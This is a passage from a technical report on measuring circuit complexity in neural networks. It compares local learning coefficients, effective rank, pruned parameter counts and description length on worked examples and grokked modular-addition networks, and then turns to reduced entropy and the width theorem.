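A more serious problem is that the estimates did not settle on a value. Within the region of stable predictions, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and the correction for higher powers was typically about 0.03% of the estimate. The LLC estimate was therefore a smooth count of the directions in which the loss curves more than a cutoff. Since the curvatures had no clear gap between large and small, a lower cutoff always included more directions. When the researchers lowered the cutoff a hundredfold, the count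 grew about sixteenfold. The features that distinguish the LLC from this count, such as the fourth powers and flat valleys of the two-weight examples, made almost no difference at any tolerance they could examine.

### What changes when the other weights are frozen

Even with perfect estimates, the LLCs of the parts may not add up to the LLC of the whole. The two-weight losses show this if we treat each weight as a part and freeze the other at its trained value:

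| Loss | LLC of each part | Sum of the parts | LLC of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

For w₁² + w₂², where the weights are independent, the LLCs of the parts add up to the LLC of the whole. For (u + v)², each weight seems essential while the other is frozen, but when both can move, a change in one can cancel a change in the other. For w₁²w₂⁴, freezing either weight at zero makes the other irrelevant, so both parts appear to have zero complexity. If we froze w₂ at 1, the LLC of w₁ would be 1/2. The complexity of a part can therefore depend on the exact values at which the other weights stopped.

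Freezing also rules out the mutual regularisation that the decomposition conjecture relies on, because the frozen circuits' weight norm can't decrease when the circuit under study needs more, or increase when that circuit needs less.

The restricted LLC also needs a set of weights that can vary, which suits subgraphs better than parameter components. A parameter component is a single vector, and if the weights can only move along it, the LLC is at most 1/2, whether the component stores one fact or carries out a long algorithm. To get a more useful number, we would first have to decide which other weights belong to the mechanism.

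For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues show that the LLC of the whole is never higher than the sum of the LLCs of its parts, and that the two are equal only if the parts don't interact. A gap is therefore a sign that we have cut through a circuit. But we can't find the true boundaries between circuits by minimising the sum, because merging two independent circuits leaves it the same, and so does splitting a circuit whose weights happen not to interact in the loss.

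A small gap between the joint LLC estimate and the sum of the separate estimates doesn't prove that components are independent. For the eight attention heads in the first layer of the Pythia model, the joint estimate is only 5.8% below the sum, so the heads look almost independent. But ablating all eight together does far more damage than the total from ablating each one separately. The heads can compensate for one another when one is missing, which is barely detectable from small changes to their weights.

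## What does effective rank measure, and what does it miss?

Effective rank is a smooth count of the directions that a matrix uses. LLC estimates are a similar count in weight space, but they need a loss and many random draws, while effective rank needs only the matrix. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) argue in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* that a circuit should have lower rank than the whole network because it processes fewer features. Braun and colleagues' penalty on rank fits this expectation.

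### Singular values and three kinds of rank

Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, scaling each one by some factor. These factors are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that aren't zero. A rank-one matrix measures how far the input extends along one direction and outputs a fixed vector multiplied by that number.

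The singular values of a trained matrix are rarely exactly zero, so its rank is usually as high as its shape allows. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed a smoother count. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where the exponent is the entropy of the shares. A common alternative is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest.

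If a matrix has singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The four jobs in the earlier example had the same shares and took an average of 1.75 bits to encode, so the effective rank is 2^1.75, or about 3.36. The stable rank is (16 + 4 + 1 + 1)/16, or 1.375.

| Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
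| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.36 | 1.375 |
| One of 10 and 99 of 0.5 | 100 | 72 | 1.25 |

The numbers differ because each measure counts weak directions differently. Rank counts a weak direction in full, while stable rank hardly counts it. Going by stable rank, the matrix in the last row has about one direction, even though the other 99 make up a fifth of the squared weights. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) therefore uses effective rank, which, unlike stable rank, predicts how far one can compress a matrix.

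All three stay the same when we rotate the input or output space, so they depend much less on the choice of coordinates than a pruned parameter count does.

### Which matrix?

An attention head uses the product of its query and key matrices to compute how much attention each token gets. In GPT-2 Small, this product is a 768-by-768 matrix with a rank of only 64, as Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) note in *Beyond Components*. The architecture sets this limit by giving each query and key 64 entries, so the rank doesn't measure what the head has learned.

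It is still better to measure the effective rank of the product than of its factors, because the factors' effective ranks can change without changing the head's scores. This happens if we stretch the space between the two matrices and undo the stretch in the second one. For example, a product with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 could come from two factors with effective rank 3.83 each, or from one with 3.36 and one with 4.

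Effective rank is harder to interpret for longer products of weight matrices, because multiplication exaggerates differences between singular values. *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the product of several random layers quickly approaches a numerical rank of 1, although its exact rank doesn't fall. A path through many layers can therefore look simple before any training.

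The rank of the activations also depends on the inputs. A matrix that copies 100 activations has rank 100, but if the inputs vary along only one direction, so do the outputs.

Finally, researchers can measure a weight update, the difference between a network's weights before and after further training. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) compared updates to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with random matrices of the same shapes. The table gives each measure as a percentage of the maximum rank.

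| Matrix | Singular values at least 1% of the largest | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from training on instructions | 97% | 82% | 10% |
| Update from training on scrambled text | 94% | 75% | 4% |
| The model's original weights | 98% | 85% | 18% |
| Random matrix | 99.6% | 93% | 44% |

The instruction update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the first measure, but 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Both measures are right, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Without the last row, a reader could take 82% as evidence of a complicated update or 10% as evidence of a simple one.

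The most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. A model can learn little from such text beyond word frequencies, so the low effective rank may be correct. But we can infer little about an update's content from its effective rank. Training on preferences between answers gave nearly the same values when Altaf swapped half the preference labels at random. A random change as large as a real update barely altered the effective rank of the full weights, even when it cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 60% to 5%.

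### Low rank in parts that do one job

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give the clearest theoretical case. They trained a toy attention head to connect two tokens when one contains a specific feature and the other contains a second specific feature. The product of its query and key matrices ended up with a single large singular value, even though the tokens could contain 20 different features. They also proved that the trained product has rank exactly 1 in an idealised version of this task.

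In a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters, researchers examined attention heads that help identify who receives an object in a sentence. One to four singular directions could typically account for a head's preference for a token. Surprisingly, these often had some of the smallest singular values. When the researchers rotated the directions at random but kept the singular values, many more directions contributed. This rotation doesn't change the effective rank of the head's matrix, so we can't use effective rank to determine how many directions the task uses.

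Ahmad and colleagues searched all of GPT-2 Small for the useful directions. They trained switches, as Gao and colleagues did, but put one on every singular direction of every attention head and layer of neurons. For most matrices, turning a direction off replaced its activations with those from a corrupted prompt.

GPT-2 Small needed about 9% of its directions to identify the recipient of an object, 5% to continue a range of years with a larger number, and 3% to choose between "he" and "she". It has about 37,000 directions, so 9% is still more than 3,000. The selected directions preserved the model's predictions much better than the same number of the strongest directions, but the exact-match score on the year task was only 0.33.

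A head from the recipient task shows why the share can be so small. One of its directions responds to the first token of the text, another separates names from actions, and a third marks names. If these are separate functions, each has a rank near 1, even though the head's matrices have ranks of 64 and 65.

Two studies of reinforcement learning (training by reward) seem to contradict each other. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that it changes only 5–30% of a model's weights, but that the updates have 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping only the strongest direction of each matrix's update recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average.

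A matrix can have few nonzero weights and still have full rank. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 100, although only 1% of its weights are nonzero. Mukherjee and colleagues counted directions regardless of whether they improve performance, and Altaf suspects that rounding creates many of the weak directions in updates stored at low precision. Cai and colleagues found that the strongest direction in each matrix was enough when scaled up to the size of the whole update, though several of the next-strongest directions also helped considerably on their own. The models needed more directions after supervised training on example answers.

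In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) set the rank limit before training. They froze a model with 32 billion parameters and trained only a rank-one addition to each matrix, using 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. This recovered 73–90% of the improvement from training all the weights. Rank-one changes can therefore be enough for most of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

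### What rank leaves out

Suppose two circuits each read one number x and write one number back. The first uses a single ReLU neuron, which stays at zero until x passes a threshold. The second uses 100 such neurons with different thresholds, so it can trace a curve with 100 bends. In both circuits, the neurons' input and output matrices each have rank 1. If we add the thresholds to the input matrix as an extra row, as Ahmad and colleagues do, its rank rises to 2 in the second circuit, but it would still be 2 with 1,000 neurons.

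Rank also doesn't depend on how precise the weights have to be. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank one has 199 free numbers. Describing the matrix takes about 400 bits if each number needs 2 bits, and about 2,000 if each needs 10.

High rank can be misleading too. Copying 1,000 activations requires a matrix of rank 1,000, but "copy everything" is a short description. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) proves this more generally. Some functions of 1,000 inputs need only about 3,000 parameters if each layer can combine a diagonal matrix with a low-rank one. An ordinary network made only of low-rank matrices can't reduce its error on these functions below a certain level, however deep or wide it is.

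Another problem is that the definition doesn't specify how to combine the ranks when a circuit has several matrices. Ward and colleagues' addition has rank 1 in each of 448 matrices, so its total rank is 448. A circuit of two matrices, each of rank 5, and a circuit of ten matrices, each of rank 1, both have a total rank of 10, but the first has a higher average and maximum. Adding the ranks makes a circuit count as more complex even if it merely passes a signal through more layers, while averaging them adds no complexity for extra layers.

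Even within one matrix, the effective ranks of separate circuits may not add up to the effective rank of the whole. Suppose two circuits use separate inputs and outputs, and one has singular values 4 and 4 while the other has 1 and 1. Each has an effective rank of 2, but the matrix that contains both has an effective rank of 3.3. Merging the circuits therefore appears to reduce complexity by 0.7, even though they share nothing and differ only in strength. Ordinary rank is 4 whether the circuits are merged or counted separately, so it doesn't favour the true division either.

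### Rank for nonlinear functions

To bring the nonlinearity back in, we can define the rank of the function a network computes. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, gives two definitions for functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which are the functions ReLU networks compute:

- The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can change when we move the input slightly.
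- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which we can split the function into two steps with only k numbers passing between them.

The Jacobian rank can be lower than the bottleneck rank, but never higher. One example is the function that moves each point in the plane outside a square to the nearest point on the square's boundary. Nearby outputs differ only in their position along the boundary, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But the boundary is a closed loop, and a single number can't represent every position on it without a jump somewhere, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

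Jacot connects these ranks to the weight norm. A network of L layers needs some minimum sum of squared weights to compute a given function. Divided by L, this minimum approaches a limit between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank as L grows. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank, k, because a very deep network can compress its input to k numbers in a few layers, pass them along unchanged, and expand them at the end. Passing k numbers through a layer takes k weights of 1, so nearly every layer adds k to the sum.

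In a linear network with L layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given overall matrix, divided by L, is exactly the sum of the matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the result is 8 for two layers, 4.47 for ten and 4.04 for a hundred. In a deep enough network, weak directions contribute nearly as much as strong ones, and the result approaches the ordinary rank, which is 4 here.

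A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite dataset. It maps each input to a different point on a line, then maps each point to the right output. A table with a million unrelated entries therefore has rank 1, the lowest possible rank above zero, even though its description is very long.

*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) adds a correction for how irregular the function is. The total cost is then roughly L times the rank, plus the correction. If a rank-one function memorises data of higher rank, the correction grows with the logarithm of the number of data points. For a million points whose true rank is 2, it is about 14, ignoring constants. One extra unit of rank adds L to the total cost, so memorising would still have a lower total cost in a network much deeper than 14 layers. Jacot has never seen training find such a solution. Jacot also proves that at great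 depth, nearly every weight matrix has as many singular values close to 1 as the function's rank, with the rest close to zero, so measuring the layers gives the same answer as measuring the function.

Transformers don't fit this theory directly, because each layer adds its output to a copy of its input, so passing numbers along adds no penalty. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, shows that training can still favour low rank, because the first and last matrices have to carry the signal. In a network without a nonlinear function, the total penalty lies between the rank and the sum of the singular values, depending on how strongly training penalises the middle layers.

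*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) replaces rank with a measure that accounts for both the nonlinearity and the tolerance. The simplest version of this measure multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to that weight, then adds up the results. If the total is R, about R²/ε² connections are enough to compute the function with error ε. The total stays the same if we duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.

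Jacot's proofs use a more complicated version of the measure and relate it to the size of the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that approximates the function. The relation is loose, so if the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the measure guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates.

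## Do the four measures agree on the same circuit?

Three examples are simple enough to compare description length, pruned parameter count, the local learning coefficient (LLC) and effective rank on the same network. The first two, a small linear network and a circuit with duplicated neurons, can be worked out by hand. Those calculations are this report's own, except for the formula for the learning coefficient of a linear network. The third is modular addition, a circuit that researchers understand well and have measured in several ways.

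### A rank-one map at different widths

A linear network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer and 10 outputs multiplies the input by one matrix and the result by another, with no nonlinear function in between. If the product of the two matrices has rank one, a single hidden neuron with 10 incoming and 10 outgoing weights can compute the same function.

Linear networks are among the few whose learning coefficient λ we can calculate exactly. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) credits Aoyagi and Watanabe with settling every combination of layer sizes and rank in 2005. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, reproduce the formula. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs, H hidden neurons and a map of rank r, it simplifies to

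λ = 50 − (20 − H − r)²/8

with an extra 1/8 if H + r is odd. If H + r is more than 20, λ is 50.

The table compares λ with the other three measures for a map whose nonzero singular values are nearly equal and that has no other special pattern. The pruned count is the smallest number of nonzero weights that can produce the map. The description takes 4 bits for the rank and 8 bits for each free parameter of a map of that rank.

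| Width | Rank | λ | Pruned count | Effective rank | Description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 20 | 1 | 156 |
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 1 | 156 |
| 10 | 5 | 47 | 80 | about 5 | 604 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 110 | about 10 | 804 |
| 30 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 1 | 156 |
| 30 | 5 | 50 | 80 | about 5 | 604 |
| 30 | 10 | 50 | 110 | about 10 | 804 |

The last three measures depend on the rank, not the width. λ, by contrast, rises from 9.5 to 50 for the rank-one map as the network gets wider, even though the function stays the same. At width 10, a tenfold increase in rank raises λ by only a quarter, and at width 30 the rank has no effect on it.

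At width 1 the network has 20 weights, but doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones doesn't change the output. This leaves 19 free parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 9.5. A second neuron isn't needed, and either its incoming or its outgoing weights have to be small to keep the output the same. The first neuron can compensate for changes in one direction on each side, which leaves nine directions per side, so the second neuron adds 9/2 and λ rises to 14. At width 10, the nine spare neurons account for 30.5 of the total λ of 40.

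λ stops rising at width 18. By then there are so many ways to produce any 10-by-10 matrix that low-rank matrices have no advantage in the exponent. The data determine all 100 entries of the product, and each contributes 1/2. (At width 18 the multiplicity is still 2, and from width 19 it is 1.) In the two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues, the leading term for 1,000 data points is about 95 bits at width 1 and 500 at width 30. The bits pay for ruling out all the other matrices that the wider network could have produced.

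These values of λ apply only to the most degenerate optimum, where the spare neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. At width 10, we could instead set only the spare neurons' outgoing weights to zero and give all ten neurons independent incoming weights. The network would still compute the same map, but changing any of the 100 outgoing weights would alter the output, so λ would be 50 instead of 40. Weight decay favours the more degenerate optimum because it has the smallest weight norm. Without weight decay, the spare neurons could keep their random incoming weights, and the higher value would apply.

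Restricting the LLC to the circuit removes the effect of width in this case. If we freeze the spare neurons at zero and let only the active neuron's weights vary, λ is 9.5 at every width. But to do this we have to know which neuron is active. If the map is spread over all ten neurons, no single neuron contains the circuit, and we would have to rotate the hidden layer first.

For larger networks we have to estimate λ by sampling. Liu and Suzuki tried this on a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons, four outputs and a map of rank three. The exact value is 6 and their estimate was 6.33, which is 5.5% too high. A relative error of this size would be small beside the difference between 9.5 and 40, but it could hide the difference between 47 and 50.

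### Ten copies of every neuron

In the first example the extra neurons were idle. They could also share the work. Suppose two neurons in one layer feed two neurons in the next through the matrix

[[2, 1], [1, 2]]

so that the first receiving neuron gets 2x₁ + x₂ and the second gets x₁ + 2x₂. Now make ten copies of each neuron in both layers and replace each entry of the matrix by a 10-by-10 block of that entry divided by 10. Each copy of the first receiving neuron gets ten signals of 0.2x₁ and ten of 0.1x₂, which again add up to 2x₁ + x₂. If the next layer averages the copies, the network computes exactly what it did before.

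The number of nonzero weights has grown from 4 to 400, but the singular values are still 3 and 1, followed by 18 zeros. Their shares of their sum are 3/4 and 1/4, so the effective rank stays at 1.75. The sum of squared weights in this matrix also stays at 10.

| Measure | Original | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, listing every weight at 8 bits | 32 | 3,200 |
| Description length, stating four entries and the number of copies | 40 | 40 |
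| Pruned count, deleting weights only | 4 | 400 |
| Pruned count, deleting neurons and rescaling the rest | 4 | 4 |
| LLC of this matrix, linear neurons | 2 | 2 |
| LLC of this matrix, smooth nonlinear neurons | 2 | 11 |
| Effective rank | 1.75 | 1.75 |

A naive code lists the weights one by one, so it needs a hundred times as many bits. A clever code lists the four original entries and uses 8 bits for the number of copies. It doesn't have to encode which neuron is a copy of which, because the order of the neurons doesn't affect the output.

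As with the circuits packed in superposition, a pruner that only deletes weights has to keep most of them. Even if we allow a 10% error, it can drop only one sending copy in ten, which leaves 360 weights. A pruner that also rescales the remaining weights can get back down to four, but only if it detects that the neurons are copies. One that only ranks weights by importance would score all the copies the same.

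We can compute the LLC here without a specially chosen operator, but the answer depends on the activation function. Suppose we freeze the rest of the network and vary only this matrix. With linear neurons, the output depends only on the sum of the weights in each block, so λ is 4/2 = 2, as before. With a smooth nonlinear function, each independent difference between the receiving copies adds another 1/4, as it did for a single duplicated neuron. There are 36 such differences, so λ is 2 + 9 = 11. With k copies, λ is k + 1, so it grows linearly with the width.

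Effective rank, which looks like the best measure here, gives the same answer only if the copies are exact. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all 400 weights, the noise largely averages out, and the four effective entries change by only about 0.01 each. But the 18 zero singular values become small positive numbers, and the effective rank doubles to about 3.5. The clever code and the clever pruner can ignore noise within the tolerance, but the definition of effective rank has no tolerance.

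### How a network adds on a clock

Modular addition differs from these examples in that nobody chose the weights. For a prime p, the task is to find the remainder of a + b after division by p. The trigonometric trick that small networks commonly use has three steps:

1. They place each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p, and store the cosine and sine of this angle. The whole number k is called the frequency.
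2. The hidden neurons combine the two angles. A neuron that squares its input, for example, turns cos x + cos y into an expression that contains the product 2 cos x cos y. Such products are what the network needs for the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, the output is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is largest when c is the right answer.

A single frequency gives the right answer by a small margin. With p = 97 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. With k = 20, the neighbours score only 0.27, but some other wrong answers come close to 1. Networks therefore add up several frequencies, so that no wrong answer scores high on all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the number of random frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows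 only with the logarithm of the modulus. Which frequencies a network uses depends partly on chance. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, and the starting weights determine which one wins.

The network could instead memorise the answers. If p is 113 and the network is trained on 20% of the table, listing the 2,554 answers takes about 17,000 bits. Describing the five frequencies the rule uses takes about 62 bits, 22 to pick them out of 56 and 8 for the strength of each. This assumes that the code already contains the rule, but even with a program of a few thousand bits to specify it, the description would be much shorter than the list.

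Networks often memorise the training examples early in a training run, give wrong answers on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalise. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and it lets researchers compare a memorising and a generalising solution in the same architecture.

### Memorising and generalising networks

In an early comparison from a 2023 hackathon, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the LLC of networks trained on addition modulo p and of networks trained on random tables, which have no rule to find. The LLC grew in proportion to p for addition and roughly in proportion to p² for the random tables. Up to p = 25, the estimate for the random tables nearly matched the number of memorised answers, apart from a constant offset. But the two sets of networks barely overlapped in size, because large random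 tables were hard to memorise to a low enough loss.

Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks for their largest prime had learned between four and seven frequencies, yet the networks' LLCs were within about 10% of one another. If each frequency is a circuit, the LLC of the whole network does not measure how many circuits it contains. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the sampler moves along directions that keep only one or two of the frequencies intact. They expect this to hold only at intermediate regularisation strengths, and they expect the LLC to grow with the number of circuits under strong regularisation.

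Compression gives the same ranking, provided the compression method is good enough. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113. To compress a network, they replaced its matrices with low-rank approximations, rounded the results, and compressed the file with bzip2. They searched for the smallest file they could make while keeping the change in the network's loss below a set tolerance. This file grew while the network memorised and shrank as the network generalised. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their files stayed large.

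With bzip2 alone, the files were 30 to 40 times larger than with the full method, and their size hardly changed during training. Most of each file was noise left over from the starting weights and from training. Rounding without the low-rank step gave files about twice as large as the full method, and did not show the fall in size for networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. So a naive code can fail to distinguish memorising from generalising, and can also make a duplicated circuit look a hundred times more complicated.

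Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, used a different code on a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They rounded each weight to one of four levels, cut the matrices into 4-by-4 blocks, and looked up how often small random programs produce each block, counting common blocks as simple. The total complexity stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply as the network began to generalise.

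Zhang and colleagues also report the result closest to a pruned count. During memorisation, the attention heads that influenced the answer were scattered over all 48 layers. At the end of training, they were concentrated in the first and last thirds, and skipping the heads in the middle layers had almost no effect on accuracy. This agrees with the other measures on the direction of change. But the remaining 32 layers are far more than the task needs, since DeMoss and colleagues trained single-layer networks to do it. The count of remaining parts therefore depends more on the architecture than on the algorithm.

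Effective rank also dropped when the regularised networks of DeMoss and colleagues generalised, and it stayed near the maximum in their other networks. So all four measures rank memorising and generalising networks in the same order.

### Where the rankings part

The table shows which of two networks is simpler under each measure. The entries for description length and pruning assume a good code and a good pruner.

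| Networks compared | Description length | Pruned count | LLC | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one and rank-ten maps, width 30 | Rank one | Rank one | Equal | Rank one |
| Rank-one map at widths 1 and 30 | Equal | Equal | Width 1 | Equal |
| Smooth nonlinear circuit and its tenfold copy | Equal | Equal | Original | Equal |
| Memorised and generalised addition | Generalised | Generalised | Generalised | Generalised, after a delay |
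| Ordinary and relabelled addition | Ordinary | Equal | Equal | Equal |

The last row comes from *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that shuffled the names of the inputs and outputs in the addition table modulo 97. Written as a polynomial, ordinary addition has two terms, x + y, while a shuffled version has 9,118. Yet a network can account for the new names by reordering the rows of its first and last matrices, so the smallest weight norm that solves the task is the same. All 30 networks trained on shuffled tables generalised, with a median accuracy of 100%. The researchers also trained 24 networks on tables that have equally long polynomials but are not renamed versions of addition, and none of these got more than 0.14% of the new cases right.

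Reordering rows changes the description length in a code that exploits the cosine waves, but not the pruned count, the LLC or the effective rank. In ordinary addition, the entries for 0, 1, 2 and so on trace a smooth wave, and the sender can state its frequency. After shuffling, the sender also has to send the order of the names, which takes about 1,500 bits for the two inputs and the output by this report's count. Those bits are information about the function, but they don't measure how hard the function is for the network to learn. The other three measures are more useful here for judging whether two networks run the same algorithm.

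The effect of width on the LLC is less clear in trained networks than in the hand-built examples. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the LLC was only slightly higher in larger networks, growing much more slowly than network size. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks of squaring neurons and found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the width, although networks of every width generalised. They conclude that a wide network is not just the small solution plus redundant neurons. This doesn't follow from the scaling alone, because copying a nonlinear neuron, as in the duplicated circuit, also makes the LLC grow in proportion to the width. The two studies used different architectures and sampler settings, so their estimates are hard to compare directly.

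Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these rank the memorising and generalising solutions differently from their measurements. In their main experiment, with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, the estimated LLC peaked before the network generalised and then fell. The formulas give between about 2,800 and 27,000 for the memorising solution but about 81,000 for a generic generalising one. This is partly because the formula for memorising keeps the hidden weights frozen and counts only the output weights, and partly because the formula for generalising assumes that all 1,024 neurons are distinct. Cullen and colleagues allow for solutions with fewer distinct neurons, and with 343 or fewer, the value for generalising would fall below the top of the memorising range. The spare neurons might then add to λ, as they do in the linear network.

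The measures also change at different times. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracks the effective rank of the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the numbers) in small networks trained on arithmetic modulo 59. Truong squares the singular values before computing their shares, which gives lower numbers than the original definition (the duplicated circuit would score 1.38 instead of 1.75). In the networks that generalised fastest, the effective rank was still about 50 when they began to answer new cases correctly, and it eventually fell to about 7. The drop typically came 18,000 steps after generalisation, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. Measuring effective rank at the moment of generalisation would therefore make the circuit seem several times more complicated than it turned out to be.

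The delay depends on details unrelated to addition. In a transformer without layer normalisation (a step that rescales the activations), 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the time the network generalised. When Truong added layer normalisation and changed nothing else, the figure was 25%. The result also depends on which matrix we measure. Truong cites a study with weak weight decay in which the rank of the embeddings stayed largely stable while the rank of the next matrix fell.

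In one group of runs, the networks became more complex by weight norm but much simpler by effective rank. Their rank was about 22 when they generalised and stayed there for a while. Then the norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4.

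## Is there a measure of complexity that does not depend on width?

The reduced entropy, the measure that comes with the decomposition conjecture's own theory, has the same value for all very wide networks. It is a property of a target function and the prior, not of any particular set of weights, and the main theorem about it is too coarse to separate one circuit from the next. (The numerical examples below are this report's own.)

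### Nats per neuron

Vaintrob and Hänni consider targets y that assign a number between −1 and 1 to every string of d bits. The loss L of a network is its average squared error over all 2ᵈ strings. If P_N is the probability that a random network of width N has a loss of at most ε, the reduced entropy is

s(y, ε) = lim −(1/N) ln P_N(L ≤ ε) as N → ∞

Strictly, this is the limit superior, in case the values do not converge. Because we use the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Before we divide by N, the quantity equals the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. We can therefore think of it as the number of nats needed to concentrate the prior on accurate networks, and of the reduced entropy as the number needed per neuron.

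Suppose every hidden neuron always has an activation of 1. The output is then the average of N outgoing weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the target is a constant 1 and the tolerance is a squared error of 0.04, the output has to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√N, so accurate networks become exponentially rare as the width grows. The negative log of the probability of drawing one is 35 nats at width 100, 324 at width 1,000 and 32,006 at width 100,000. Per neuron, that is 0.350, 0.324 and 0.320 nats, and the limit is (1 − 0.2)²/2 = 0.32.

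The total grows with the network's width because the average moves only if the neurons' outgoing weights shift together, and each neuron's shift adds to the total. In a typical accurate network, these weights still follow a bell curve with about the same spread, but centred near 0.8 instead of 0.

Measuring complexity per neuron makes sense only with mean-field scaling. Under standard scaling, we divide the sum of the outgoing weights by √N instead of N, so the output has a standard deviation of 1 at every width. The output falls between 0.8 and 1.2 about 9.7% of the time, which corresponds to 2.3 nats for the whole network. Divided among N neurons, this goes to zero as the width grows. The same would happen with any other target value, so the complexity per neuron can't be used to distinguish easy targets from hard ones in this limit. *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*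 (2022) reports a related result for the kernel limit, that after a suitable change of variables, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior vanishes as the width grows.

### Counting examples instead

Vaintrob also uses a looser measure that doesn't depend on width. It is the number of random training examples a mean-field network of any width needs to learn the task. More data beyond that hardly changes the learned function. If we think of neurons as having jobs, this number, rather than the parameter count, limits how many jobs a network needs.

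A counting argument connects the two measures. Suppose a learner has to choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, so that 1,000 bits identify any one of them. A function that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻¹⁰⁵⁴, of getting 10,000 random examples all right. Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about e⁶⁹³, the chance that any such function fits all the examples is below e⁻³⁶⁰. A learner that fits them all has therefore almost certainly found a function that is wrong on fewer than 10% of inputs. The number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to the number of bits.

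This argument fails at infinite width. The total entropy is N times the reduced entropy, so it grows without limit, and the number of examples required would be infinite. Vaintrob and Hänni solve this problem by showing that an infinitely wide network with low reduced entropy behaves almost exactly like a much smaller one. They then apply the counting argument to the smaller networks.

### The width theorem

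Take a family of targets, one for each number of input bits d, and keep the depth of the networks fixed. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that the following statements are either all true or all false:

1. An infinitely wide mean-field network learns the targets from polynomially many examples.
2. A mean-field network of polynomial width learns them from polynomially many examples.
3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the targets with an error that tends to zero.
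4. The reduced entropy of the targets is polynomial.

"Polynomial" means the quantity stays below some fixed power of d. For 100 bits, d³ is a million, while 2ᵈ is about 10³⁰. The fourth statement can fail, but the reduced entropy is always finite because a network with roughly one neuron per input string can memorise the entire table. The theorem therefore separates targets that have a small network from those that need something closer to a table.

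The third statement is only that a small network exists, perhaps one somebody built by hand, and it doesn't involve learning. It is surprising that the existence of such a network is enough for an infinitely wide network to find the function from a modest amount of data, and that the infinitely wide network can't learn anything more.

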